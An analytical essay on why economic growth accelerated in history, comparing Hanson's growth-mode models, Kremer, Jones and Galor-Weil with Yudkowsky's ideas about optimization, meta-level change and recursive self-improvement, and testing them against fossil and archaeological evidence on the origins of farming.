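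That schedule is hard to believe for the period before anyone used factories. If their productivity had always grown by 1.2% a year, it would have been about 150,000 times lower a thousand years before adoption than at adoption. It is also unclear who would have been improving methods that nobody used. Hanson himself wrote in IEEE Spectrum that most small gains come from hands-on builders and users, so things improve more the more people use them.

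The rate also stops being constant when economists fit the model to detailed English data. In Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk's *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (2020), factory productivity grows by 10% every 25 years from 1745 to 1870 and by 27% every 25 years from 1895, an increase from about 0.4% to almost 1% a year. They chose the lower figure partly to keep birth rates from falling too early, so it is not a direct measurement. But in this version, the switch between methods accounts for only part of the acceleration.

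### Thresholds of size, density or technique

Hanson took his threshold of size, density or technique from economic models in which a faster growth mode needs a minimum scale. The threshold was the simplest explanation he found for why an economy that can grow faster didn't do so earlier.

In an argument about machines taking over human jobs, he compares crossing a threshold to a sea rising against a coast. While the shore is steep, each extra metre of water covers little new land. When the water reaches the edge of a wide plateau, one more metre floods a huge area, even though the sea is still rising at the same pace.

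Hanson also suggests a version that depends on luck, in which a larger economy has more chances to discover the next mode. Suppose each unit of output brings the same small chance *c* per year, and the economy grows at a steady rate *g*. Adding up all past output gives about *y* ÷ *g* when output has reached *y*, so

chance that nobody has found the new mode = e^(−*cy*/*g*)

The discovery has a 10% chance of having happened by the time output reaches 0.105 × *g*/*c*, and a 90% chance by 2.3 × *g*/*c*, which is 22 times larger. Hanson says that this version also makes the shift come at roughly a predetermined size, but that range spans four and a half doublings of output, which take about 4,000 years in the farming era.

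The formula also implies that a faster-growing economy typically gets larger before it finds the next mode, because it spends less time at each size. In Hanson's preferred fit, farming grew 246 times as fast as foraging. If *c* stayed the same, the shift to industry should have come at about 246 times the output of the shift to farming. In his fit, output grew about 190-fold between the two shifts. The match is surprisingly good, but luck could have moved either shift by several doublings of output, and there is no particular reason to think that industry was exactly as hard to discover as farming.

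In the version with luck, the whole economy makes more attempts each year, while each person makes as many as before and is no better at innovating. With a fixed threshold, the total number of attempts doesn't have to rise either, because a constant flow of innovations would eventually reach the threshold. If the new mode is a better way of spreading or finding ideas, the other rates rise too after the shift, and accumulation explains only the timing of the shift.

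### Education and property rights as triggers

Unified growth theory is meant to explain stagnation, takeoff and falling birth rates within a single model. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 version, a growing population speeds up technological change until education becomes valuable enough that parents choose to have fewer, better-educated children, who then innovate faster. Hansen and colleagues contrast this with the two-technology model, which takes technological progress as given and describes only its consequences.

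In Galor and Weil's account, the economy's total rate of innovation rises at first only because there are more people. The accumulation of innovations then causes a takeoff, which makes people more inventive, so the rate per person rises as well.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, published as an article in 2001, gives property rights a much larger role. If inventors can profit from their discoveries, more people will spend their time looking for them. The number of new ideas in a year is

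new ideas = *δ* × (number of people searching)^0.75 × (stock of ideas)^0.5

where *δ* is a constant. The power of 0.75 is there because searchers sometimes find the same thing, so twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. The power of 0.5 means that past discoveries make new ones easier. The share of workers who search equals the share of output that goes to inventors, which is Jones's measure of property rights.

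In his simulation, the world produced 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. Population growth contributed a factor of 108, help from earlier ideas a factor of 4, and property rights a factor of 245. Removing the exponent of 0.75 shows how the three rates of innovation changed.

| New ideas per year | Twentieth century compared with 25,000–10,000 BC |
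|---|---|
| Whole economy | 110,000 times as many |
| Per person | about 200 times as many |
| Per person searching | about one seventh as many |

Individual searchers became less productive, because duplicated effort outweighed the help they got from earlier ideas. The rate of innovation per person still rose, because a much larger share of people were searching. A growing stock of methods had little to do with this rise, which corresponds to the "more effort each" row of the valley example.

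Jones inferred the strength of property rights rather than measuring it. He assumed that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century, and for earlier periods he worked out the share that would make the simulated population match the historical figures. Printing, schools or better scientific methods would therefore also show up as "property rights" if they increased invention. Some of the results are odd. For example, the share is zero between 500 BC and AD 600, although that period includes Euclid and the Roman Empire. Jones's factor of 245 measures how much growth in ideas the number of people and the stock of knowledge leave unexplained.

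Accumulation still matters in Jones's model. If inventors' share stays constant at 0.5% and there are no other shocks, an industrial revolution still happens, because more people produce more ideas, which support more people. Without the twentieth-century rise in inventors' share, it comes more than 300 years later. Jones concludes that something like an industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the parameter values he considers plausible, but that the one that happened was not.

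### Could a threshold explain any date?

A threshold that nobody can observe in advance can explain a shift in 1250 as easily as one in 1750. Kremer similarly complains that models with sudden breaks rarely predict when the break will come. In the calculation above, halving the factories' initial productivity delays the switch by only 58 years, and there is no record of how productive a factory would have been before the first one was built. Hansen and colleagues chose their factory figures so that the switch would happen in 1745.

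Their study still contains a partial reply. Wages, rents and prices show how productive English farming was, which limits when the switch could have happened. Farming productivity peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for 300 years, which gave other methods time to catch up. They argue that the switch could not realistically have come much earlier, even allowing for plausible errors in the data. But the data do not explain why it came in 1745 rather than 1845.

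A threshold is easier to test when it applies to many separate societies. If a region must reach a certain population before it can change, larger isolated regions should change first, as Kremer's ranking suggests they did. Collard and colleagues propose a threshold to explain the conflicting results on toolkits. Population may make no difference to a group's tools until the group exceeds about 12,000 people, roughly the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier study. They arrived at that figure after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data. If it is right, then among farming groups below that size, larger ones should have no better tools than smaller ones.

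## What would it mean for the search for innovations itself to speed up?

In most of the models so far, growth speeds up even though people search for new methods much as they always have. In his November 2008 post *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky considered what happens to a trend when something that had stayed fixed begins to change. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. If engineers could think a million times faster, the trend would be a poor guide to how fast chips would improve.

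Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about economic history in June. Hanson plotted output against time, but Yudkowsky wanted to plot what a search finds against the search power that goes into it. He thought this relationship might still hold after the searchers had changed.

### Optimization as the search for rare things

If you take a car apart and put the pieces back together at random, you almost certainly won't get a vehicle of any kind, let alone one as good as the car. A car is a very rare arrangement of its parts, and the rarer the things an optimization process finds, the more powerful Yudkowsky considers it. If one possibility in *N* is at least as good as the one found, then

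bits of optimization = log₂ *N*

Each extra bit halves the size of the target. Forty bits corresponds to one possibility in about a trillion, so a blind search would need about a trillion tries to do as well.

Before life began, the results of a search had no influence on what was tried next. A star that burned for longer, for example, had no effect on the next star to form. This changed with the first molecule that copied itself. Some of its copies contained errors, and a few of those errors made the copies better at copying themselves. Their copies varied in turn. Yudkowsky thinks this new kind of search mattered far more than the number of copies.

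Suppose the first replicators had multiplied to a few tons, and someone replaced them all with a few dozen modern cells. Almost all the living matter on Earth would disappear, so someone who measured only the quantity of life would record a huge loss. Yet evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years. Given enough food, the cells would regain the lost mass in fewer than 60 doublings, which takes bacteria a few days.

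### What sets the speed of a search

To the resources and efficiency of a search, Yudkowsky adds a third factor, its slope. The valley of farmers can illustrate all three.

| Factor | Meaning | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | What the search has to work with | There are ten times as many farmers |
| Efficiency | How much search a given amount of resources yields | Farmers learn which changes are worth trying |
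| Slope | How many good possibilities lie close to what exists now, and how good they are | A new crop arrives that is easy to improve |

If the share of successful trials rises from one in 200 to one in 20, the farmers may be searching better, or there may be more to find. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two, though nobody can run it on the distant past. If farmers who still searched in the old way were given the new crop and also succeeded once in 20 trials, the rise would be explained by there being more to find, not by better searching.

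Efficiency is a curve rather than a single number, because twice the resources may yield less than twice the search. Yudkowsky's example is a population in which useful mutations vary in size, with small gains common and large ones rare. He guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution would speed up only with the logarithm of the population. This is correct if the gains follow an exponential distribution and only the best mutation in each generation survives. Among *n* useful mutations,

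best gain ≈ average gain × (ln *n* + 0.58)

If mutations bring an average gain of 1%, the best of 1,000 brings 7.5% and the best of 10,000 brings 9.8%. A population ten times as large therefore evolves only about 30% faster. In Kremer's model, growth rises in proportion to population because no invention displaces another.

Sexual reproduction makes biology somewhat more like Kremer's case, because a descendant can inherit useful mutations that arose in two different individuals. Without it, such mutations usually compete and one is lost. Sex can therefore let a population keep more of its useful mutations, even if its size and the mutations available stay the same.

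### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky calls the things a search produces its object level, and the way the search works its meta level. In biology, a cat is at the object level and natural selection is at the meta level. Natural selection is far simpler than a cat, since it consists of little more than variation, reproduction and unequal survival. Sex, which added the mixing of genes to that procedure, was a rare meta-level change.

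In human history, a bridge is an object-level innovation, while science is a meta-level one because it is a way of making discoveries. Yudkowsky also puts writing at the meta level.

Animal brains also search, but for hundreds of millions of years their searches had little lasting effect. Whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Humans can search in almost any field and pass on what they find. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design.

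Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about how unlikely such a speed-up would have seemed in advance. Two observers who have seen only evolution discuss the first humans to use language. The sceptic supposes that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection. The believer predicts that in a billion years, brains will need as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts. Both are far too cautious. The dialogue illustrates well how a new kind of search can make a long record useless for prediction, but it is weak evidence that this usually happens, because Yudkowsky chose a case whose outcome he knew.

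### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky compares natural selection and the human brain to interpreters, which are computer programs that carry out the instructions in other programs. Those other programs can change completely while the interpreter stays the same. Similarly, new species hardly ever change how selection works, and new tools have not rebuilt the brains that invent tools. He calls a meta level like this "protected".

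Science and writing change how people think, but he considers their effect on the brain shallow. No known training can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein, and telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. In a later post he divided human thought into five levels.

| Level | Example | Last ten thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive (what builds the brain) | Natural selection | Roughly constant |
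| Cognitive (the brain's own workings) | Memory, vision | Roughly constant |
| Metaknowledge (how to find things out) | Science, professional specialisation | Improved, with some major insights |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Accumulated, with discoveries leading to more discoveries |
| Object level | Building a bridge | Grew exponentially or somewhat faster |

Yudkowsky first described knowledge as growing exponentially too, but then said he was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all the time before, although he could believe that it had produced more goods.

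The brain may not have been completely protected. Clark suggests in *A Farewell to Alms* that some populations evolved more patient and industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky calls the idea crazy, but says that even if it were true, it would mean only a few small adjustments, far less than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Sexual selection earlier in human evolution is a better exception. If our ancestors preferred clever mates, as Yudkowsky himself suggests, then their brains influenced how later brains evolved.

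### Cascades, cycles and recursion

One discovery can lead to another in several ways, and Yudkowsky thinks they have very different effects on growth.

In a cascade, one innovation opens the way to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Yudkowsky guesses that a similar cascade occurred when our ancestors diverged from those of chimpanzees. Understanding other minds may have helped them understand their own. That could have made language possible, and language could have led to politics and a contest of wits. Natural selection need not have worked any faster during this time; as Yudkowsky puts it, "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". Hanson uses a similar image of a steadily rising sea that reaches a plateau.

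A cycle is a loop that repeats, as when a business reinvests its profits. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each neutron leads on average to *k* more, and *k* is below 1, then a single neutron starts a chain with a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

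neutrons. When *k* is 0.9994, the total is about 1,700 and the chain dies out. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. A cycle can therefore behave very differently after a tiny change, even though nothing about the individual steps is new.

Repeating a discovery like calculus doesn't double its power, but calculus made a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky calls this kind of knowledge an insight. Hanson answered that insights probably vary enormously in scope, with many small ones and very few as broad as calculus.

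Recursion means that whatever does the searching also improves its own ability to search. This doesn't guarantee acceleration. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can also optimize itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and it uses the time saved to find proportionally more improvements. Those add 4%, the next round adds 0.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game, but its improvements to itself soon stopped leading to further ones.

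### From a line to a hyperbola

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) expresses these ideas mathematically with an example about money. A man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year. He now earns $100,500 a year, so his cumulative earnings still rise in a straight line, but slightly more steeply. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his investment grows by 4% a year and doubles about every 17 years.

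Yudkowsky's test for strong feedback is to imagine that a man finds $10,000 that fell from the sky. The windfall raises his income from then on if he usually invests half of what he finds, but not if he spends his money as it comes.

The hyperbolic equation from earlier covers all these cases. Multiplying both sides by *y* turns the growth rate into the amount added each year:

yearly change in *y* = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*)

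As before, growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and hyperbolic if *B* is above 0. If *B* is −1, size does not affect speed, so growth is linear. The table shows four quantities that start at 1 and at first grow by 0.01 a year.

| Speed is proportional to | *B* | Year 50 | Year 90 | Year 99 | Year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant speed) | −1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Square root of size | −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
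| Size | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Square of size | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | infinite since year 100 |

The square-root case has feedback, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The stock of ideas in Jones's model would grow this way if the number of people searching stayed constant.

Yudkowsky applied his test to Moore's Law by imagining that engineers at the chip maker Intel used computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, which would mean that better chips had little effect on how fast chips improved. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use many of them together.

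If the engineers' own minds ran on the chips they designed, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling. The next doubling would then take nine months instead of eighteen, the one after that four and a half, and all of them would fit within three years of the start. He regarded this as an illustration, not a forecast, because physical limits would stop the speedup.

Hanson called the model extremely stark because it leaves out factors that even the simplest growth models include. He also complained that "recursion" could mean either accelerating growth, which would have to be shown for any particular loop, or a loop of causes that encourage one another, which might not accelerate. Yudkowsky said he instead meant making the speed of a process depend on what it has already produced rather than on elapsed time. He agreed that with weak returns, growth could be slower than before.

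That definition doesn't require a better way of searching. Kremer's model meets it even though each person stays equally inventive, because the feedback works entirely through resources. A hyperbola in the historical record would therefore be evidence of strong feedback, but not of a change in how people search for innovations.

### How much the account predicts about history

Yudkowsky accepts that growth can accelerate exponentially without any meta-level change, because the more people know, the more opportunities they may have to improve on it. He also accepts that some object-level innovations have enormous effects because they open up many new possibilities. Hanson had called Yudkowsky's view "meta-level determinism" and derived predictions from it to test against history, but Yudkowsky thought this reading was too simple.

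He considers meta-level changes rare, so he expects most of history to follow the slope. In biology, they are rare because a change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later disappears unless it also helps its carriers within the next few generations. This is why biologists find the origin of sex puzzling. In human societies, people invest too little in better ways of searching because the benefits are uncertain, take time to arrive and go mostly to others.

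He made one rough numerical guess. If a series of drugs became available that each raised intelligence by five IQ points, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years, because such drugs would affect the protected level only slightly. His other predictions were qualitative, like a biologist's prediction that there should be no rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, when most of the main animal groups appear. He admitted that his theory had many unknown quantities, including the shape of the efficiency curve and the number of easy discoveries nearby.

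Because slope, resources and efficiency are all free to vary, this explanation could fit almost any growth curve after the fact, which is a serious weakness in an account of the past. Hanson's unseen thresholds have the same problem, but with fewer unknowns.

### Where does the meta level begin?

The line between object and meta level is hard to draw even in Yudkowsky's examples. A cell encloses a set of genes, so they succeed or fail together. Yudkowsky thinks this mostly improved the slope, by making specialisation possible, and did not quite change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. But he concedes that anyone who counts sex as a meta-level innovation should probably count cells too, and that the choice is a matter of taste.

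DNA is even harder to classify. It stores hereditary information separately from the molecules that do the cell's work, which opened up a huge range of new designs. It also copies that information more accurately, so a lineage can preserve more of it. The first effect looks like slope and the second like a better search. Yudkowsky says his abstractions are already breaking down here, and he calls the boundaries between his five levels "semi-arbitrary".

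Hanson objected that many important innovations let people change things they previously had to accept, and that each one makes it easier to improve everything else. He asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Yudkowsky replied that using farming to support more full-time inventors is plainly different from a mind rewriting its own workings, and that people have to recognise the difference before they can discuss whether the effects would be similar. People continue to use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all the work.

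A distinction can be useful even if its boundary is blurred, as with day and night. Hanson's deeper objection was that anyone can invent new categories, so we should check that they work on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked which categories an observer could have tested before humans existed and then used to foresee human intelligence. Hanson granted that such an observer might not have had enough evidence. That answer limits what we can learn from familiar cases, but it gives no reason to trust Yudkowsky's categories over others.

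### What unit measures a better search?

To show that a search has become more efficient, we have to measure what it finds. Bits of optimization are a good measure in theory, but nobody knows how many ploughs are possible or what fraction of them are at least as good as a given one. Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this measure does not correspond very directly to most of what history records, and suggested that it might be wiser to use observable quantities to reason about growth.

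Biologists have the same difficulty. George Williams, an evolutionary biologist, pointed out that the liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, passes through a far more complicated series of forms than a frog, so it is unclear which is more advanced. Yudkowsky proposed instead measuring how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change, which biologists could at least do in a laboratory. But a larger population or a steeper fitness slope could also speed up the replacement, so this would measure the overall speed of the search, not its efficiency.

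Yudkowsky saw no common unit for measuring human discoveries. He also said that economists treated inventors as a black box, but withdrew the remark after Hanson and another reader referred him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain where technological progress comes from. Economists in this field often deal with the lack of a common unit by inferring the flow of ideas from its effect on output or population, as Jones did. Because the resulting measure is derived from growth, it can't provide independent evidence that better searching caused the growth.

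## Do the earlier shifts match changes in how innovations were found?

If growth sped up because the search for innovations improved, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the largest changes in how that search worked. Hanson proposed this check in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, his June 2008 reply to Yudkowsky.

### Hanson's test

Yudkowsky wrote that a few changes to the meta level, such as sex and science, each began a new epoch in which everything went faster. Hanson read this as a theory of growth with three ranks of innovation.

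| Kind of innovation | Examples | Expected effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A new dominant search process | Natural selection; human brains with culture | By far the largest jumps |
| An improvement in how that process works | Cells and sex in biology; writing and science in human history | Much smaller jumps |
| An object-level innovation that opens the way to others | Any other important invention | Smaller still |

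Hanson then compared the ranking with what we know of the past. The fossil record contains five events that biologists traditionally call dramatic. None of them started a new dominant process, at most two improved an existing one, and human culture is barely noticeable beside them. The more recent record has three strong jumps, to humans, to farming and to industry. He judged them similar in size, but Yudkowsky's theory implies that the jump to humans should be much larger than the others. The theory also seemed to imply that writing had caused farming and that scientific thinking had caused industry, and Hanson found neither plausible.

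He concluded that meta-level innovations are probably stronger than others, all else equal, but that the connection is much weaker than Yudkowsky supposed. For example, an AI that could rewrite itself might not be able to identify which changes were worth making.

### Do fossils measure the speed of evolution?

In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected, Yudkowsky went through Hanson's five events and gave his own view of each.

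| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened a rich new range of designs; arguably meta-level |
| Bacteria that grow in threads | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | The clearest meta-level change |
| Animals | 0.6 | Cells with the same genes could specialise, but selection worked as before |

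Natural selection can't appear in this list because it began before there were cells to leave fossils, so we can't infer from its absence how much it mattered.

If sex greatly sped up evolution, the next big events should have followed more quickly. The gap before sex was 700 million years, the gap from sex to animals was 500 million, and the gap from animals to humans was about 600 million, so there was no great acceleration. This is a crude test, because biologists chose these events in hindsight and the gaps depend on the choice.

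Yudkowsky's main objection was that new kinds of fossil don't measure how fast organisms improve. He recalled a dispute about the Cambrian period, when the main groups of animals separated. One biologist asked why evolution was so much more creative then than now. Another answered that the differences between the groups were small at the time and look important only because we know what the groups later became.

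Counting organisms doesn't work either, because an evolutionary improvement can reduce the population. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food. It will replace the old kind, and the same supply of rabbits will then feed 9% fewer wolves.

Hanson had already conceded that the fossil record was too poor for a close match. He claimed only that it did not strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking. That is correct, but the record is not strong evidence against the ranking either. One of Hanson's readers questioned whether human culture is so hard to notice, since the large mammals of North America disappeared around the time people arrived.

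The wolf example is less of a problem for human history, because Hanson wanted to explain why population and output began to grow faster, so those are the right things to measure. Population figures do miss some innovations, since better weapons, for example, may leave population unchanged or reduce it.

### Are the three later jumps the same size?

The jumps to farming and to industry compare one human economy with the next, but the jump to humans compares two different things, the growth of animal brains and the growth of human population. Hanson says in IEEE Spectrum that the earlier a transition is, the more speculative it is.

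A fairer comparison would use the growth in numbers of our ape ancestors, which was probably close to zero, since few wild species keep increasing for millions of years. Any growth is infinitely faster than zero growth. Hanson reasons this way about natural selection in his 2022 post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, which gives the four jumps as factors of 60, 120, 240 and infinity. If human culture also started from zero growth, its jump ranks with natural selection's as the largest, which fits Yudkowsky's theory.

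Measuring a jump from a baseline of zero growth would prove little, because the ratio would be infinite however slow the new growth was. The early human population doubled every 224,000 years, which is growth of about 0.0003% a year. So the similar sizes of the three jumps are weak evidence against Yudkowsky, and changing the baseline provides equally weak evidence for him.

Yudkowsky's ranking does better when the measure is how far the winners pulled ahead of everyone else. He counted two occasions on which something took over the world, and he excluded farming and industry. Hanson agrees that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other and that humans left chimpanzees far behind, while early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. He attributes the difference to how easily rivals could copy the winners, since a forager could learn to plant seeds but a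 chimpanzee could not acquire human genes.

Foragers could take up farming by copying it, but in much of Europe farming spread mainly as farmers moved in. According to SciTechDaily's *Ancient DNA Reveals Europe’s Last Hunter-Gatherers Survived Thousands of Years Longer*, the arrival of farming brought a major change of ancestry across most of Europe. But in the wetlands of what are now Belgium and the Netherlands, local foragers took up parts of farming from about 4500 BC with few immigrants, most of whom were women who married in and brought their skills.

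### Yudkowsky's account of farming

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had read too much into his post. Farming had not even crossed his mind as a major innovation when he wrote it. Asked to fit it in, he described five steps:

1. Evolution gives humans language, an understanding of causes and the ability to plan.
2. People work out that sowing seeds will give them plants months later, and they tell their friends and children. This has no direct effect on how well anyone searches.
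3. Some regions go from well-fed foragers to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. More people are now searching, though each may do it slightly worse.
4. Farmers produce a surplus, tax collectors take it, and governments, cities and full-time specialists follow.
5. People in the cities invent writing.

Farming is thus an object-level trick that supplied more resources for the search and eventually led to changes in the search itself. Hanson immediately asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if such changes did not cause the past ones.

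Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November, doubting that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing and telephones. He put more weight on specialists, because one person who spends a lifetime on a subject may achieve more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then.

He also argued that an innovation need not be meta-level to have a large effect. Between the first animals and the first humans, brains became much more sophisticated, but evolution kept working the same way.

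Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson's question was, in effect, that history shows how fast progress goes without recursion, and that recursion would change the pace. This answer is consistent, but it makes his forecast hard to test against history, because no past shift involved a mind that could redesign itself. To address this, he proposed in 2013 that each side write down how much further improvement it expected from a given investment in thinking, and say which of these assumptions history could refute.

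By the end of the exchange, they disagreed less about the past than their opening posts suggest. Hanson proposed they agree that an innovation's effect depends on far more than whether it is meta-level, such as how many new possibilities it opens. He accepted that writing was part of the series of changes around farming, and he considered specialisation a more promising main cause, though still a doubtful one. He also said that by "farming" he meant whatever had made growth jump about a hundredfold at that time, whether or not it was the planting of crops.

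### Culture and language

Both men think human culture changed how innovations arise and survive. In his 2022 post, Hanson says culture fairly clearly caused the shift to humans. Of the jumps in Hanson's human record, this one best fits the idea that growth follows improvements in the search for innovations.

But the change was gradual. Human brains roughly tripled in size over the past two or three million years, so the capacity for culture was still developing throughout Hanson's foraging era. Toolmakers made hand axes of much the same design for over a million years. Culture was a new and ultimately far more powerful kind of search, but early on an observer could have watched it for a hundred thousand years and seen almost nothing happen. Yudkowsky's ranking may be right about how much culture mattered in the end, but a change at the highest level need not bring fast growth at once.

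Language is harder to judge. Hanson lists it, along with sex and writing, among the innovations that look important but did not change the growth rate when they appeared. But nobody knows when language began, and three population estimates for two million years are too few to show whether growth changed. Suppose the population grew from half a million in 750,000 BC to 2 million in 100,000 BC, doubling every 325,000 years. If language then spread and the population reached 4 million by 10,000 BC, that doubling took only 90,000 years. Growth would have become 3.6 times as fast without changing any of Hanson's three estimates.

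### From wild grain to writing

Archaeologists can trace the beginnings of farming in much more detail, and they find that the change was very gradual. About 15,000 years ago, the Natufians, foragers in the Levant, were already harvesting wild grain systematically. A University of Haifa team examined 158 of their sickle blades under microscopes and compared the wear with that on 22 reconstructed sickles used to cut wild grain. According to JNS's *Israeli researchers find evidence of grain cultivation 15,000 years ago*, every blade had cut grain, and people had harvested it at different stages of ripeness over several weeks. The headline's claim of cultivation goes further than the evidence, because the wear shows only that people reaped grain. The researchers infer that people may also have saved and sown some of the seed.

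People in southwest Asia were cultivating wild cereals by about 11,000 years ago. Archaeologists had taken unusually large grains from that period as a sign that farmers were already changing the plants. A team led by Jade Whitlam at Oxford tested this with grain from the southern Levant. *Developmental plasticity and genetic selection shaped cereal evolution in the Early Holocene* dates some of that grain to between 9400 and 8700 BC. The carbon in a charred grain records how much water the plant had. SciTechDaily's *11,000-Year-Old Grains Reveal a Surprise About the Origins of Agriculture* reports that the large barley grains had grown in wetter conditions than the small ones. The plants were still wild, and the weeds among them were kinds that grow in undisturbed soil. A good water supply explains the large grains better than selection by farmers does.

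The later steps were slow too. *Ancient grains illuminate the mosaic origin of domesticated wheat* (Lev-Mirom, Ashkenazy and colleagues, 2026) finds that wheat was domesticated in several stages. *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* (Guo, Jayakodi and colleagues) notes that earlier research had ruled out a single origin for barley. *The story of maize, written in bones* (Guarino, 2026) recounts that foragers in Mexico began to select and plant the wild ancestor of maize more than 9,000 years ago. For thousands of years it only supplemented the diet of people who kept moving, and it became a staple about 4,000 years ago.

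Hanson's 2008 explanation was that people had finally learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. The Natufians fit this well, because they settled down and stored food long before anyone domesticated cereals. Mexico fits less well, because people there had maize for about 5,000 years before they lived in permanent farming villages. In both places, though, knowledge built up over a very long time, and no single discovery stands out as the start of farming.

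It is less certain that the knowledge was all in people's heads. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, report that scholars increasingly regard early domestication as slow and unintended, though they have reached no consensus. Wild cereals drop their seeds when ripe. Anyone who carries home the ears that are still whole and later sows some of the grain favours plants that keep their seeds, intentionally or not. If domestication began this way, natural selection did much of the searching at its old pace, under conditions that people created.

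The order of events also bears on what could have caused what.

| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13,000 BC | Natufians systematically harvest wild grain |
| 9000 BC | People in southwest Asia cultivate wild cereals |
| Before 7000 BC | Foragers in Mexico begin to domesticate maize |
| 6060 to 3650 BC | Growth shifts to the farming rate in Hanson's preferred model |
| 3300 BC | Mesopotamians begin to write |
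| 2000 BC | Maize becomes a staple in the Mexican highlands |

Writing came more than 5,000 years after cultivation. By then, the shift to farming in Hanson's model was about 94% complete, so writing can't have caused it. Hanson made this point, and Yudkowsky's own five steps imply it. Mesopotamia's large cities and full-time scribes also came too late to have started the shift.

Writing did not set off a clear jump in growth either. World population grew somewhat faster in the last thousand years BC and more slowly in the thousand years after that, with no lasting rise in the growth rate. This is the best evidence from the farming era against a close link between meta-level changes and growth. The link could still exist with a long delay, since hardly anyone could read at first and most of what scribes wrote was of no use to farmers. But a delay of several thousand years would make it almost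 impossible to tell which invention caused a given speed-up.

### Why did farming begin in so many places after the ice age?

People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, including southwest Asia and Mexico. *The sleeping crops of eastern North America* describes that region's own native crops, and *Unravelling domestication* reports evidence that coffee, finger millet and the cereal t'ef came from the Ethiopian highlands. All this happened within the last 12,000 years or so, although people with modern brains had existed for far longer. A lucky genius or a change in the brain can't easily explain this, because neither would have reached such distant peoples at nearly the same time.

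In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed that the climate made farming practically impossible during the last ice age. The air was dry and contained less carbon dioxide, so plants grew poorly. The climate also swung sharply within decades or centuries, so people who depended on a few crops would have been ruined before they learned to grow them well. After the ice age the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier. Groups that got more food from their land could then outgrow their neighbours, so in the long run farming became hard to avoid.

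A calculation with Hanson's own figures supports them. If foragers doubled their numbers every 224,000 years, they grew by only 0.6% in the 2,000 years between the first cultivation in southwest Asia and the first steps towards maize. If farming had to wait until a foraging economy reached a certain size or density, then when southwest Asia reached that threshold, the foragers who later began cultivating maize must already have been within 0.6% of it. That is hard to believe without a common trigger.

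A threshold of knowledge is a little easier to defend, because the first Americans came from Asia and brought much the same general skills. But they had never seen the wild ancestor of maize, and they had at most tens of thousands of years to learn about American plants. People in southwest Asia had lived among wild cereals for much longer, yet both groups began farming at nearly the same time.

Forager populations may have grown much faster than Hanson's curve implies once the ice age ended, as the radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado suggest. That would make the coincidence less surprising, but the climate would probably have caused the faster growth, so it would still be the trigger.

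The climate can't be the whole explanation. The previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, lasted for thousands of years, and our species already lived in Africa and the Levant, but as far as anyone knows, nobody farmed. Something else must have changed since then, such as the stock of tools and knowledge, the number of people or perhaps the way they thought. Hanson's accumulated innovations fit here as a condition that had to be met before a better climate could lead to farming.

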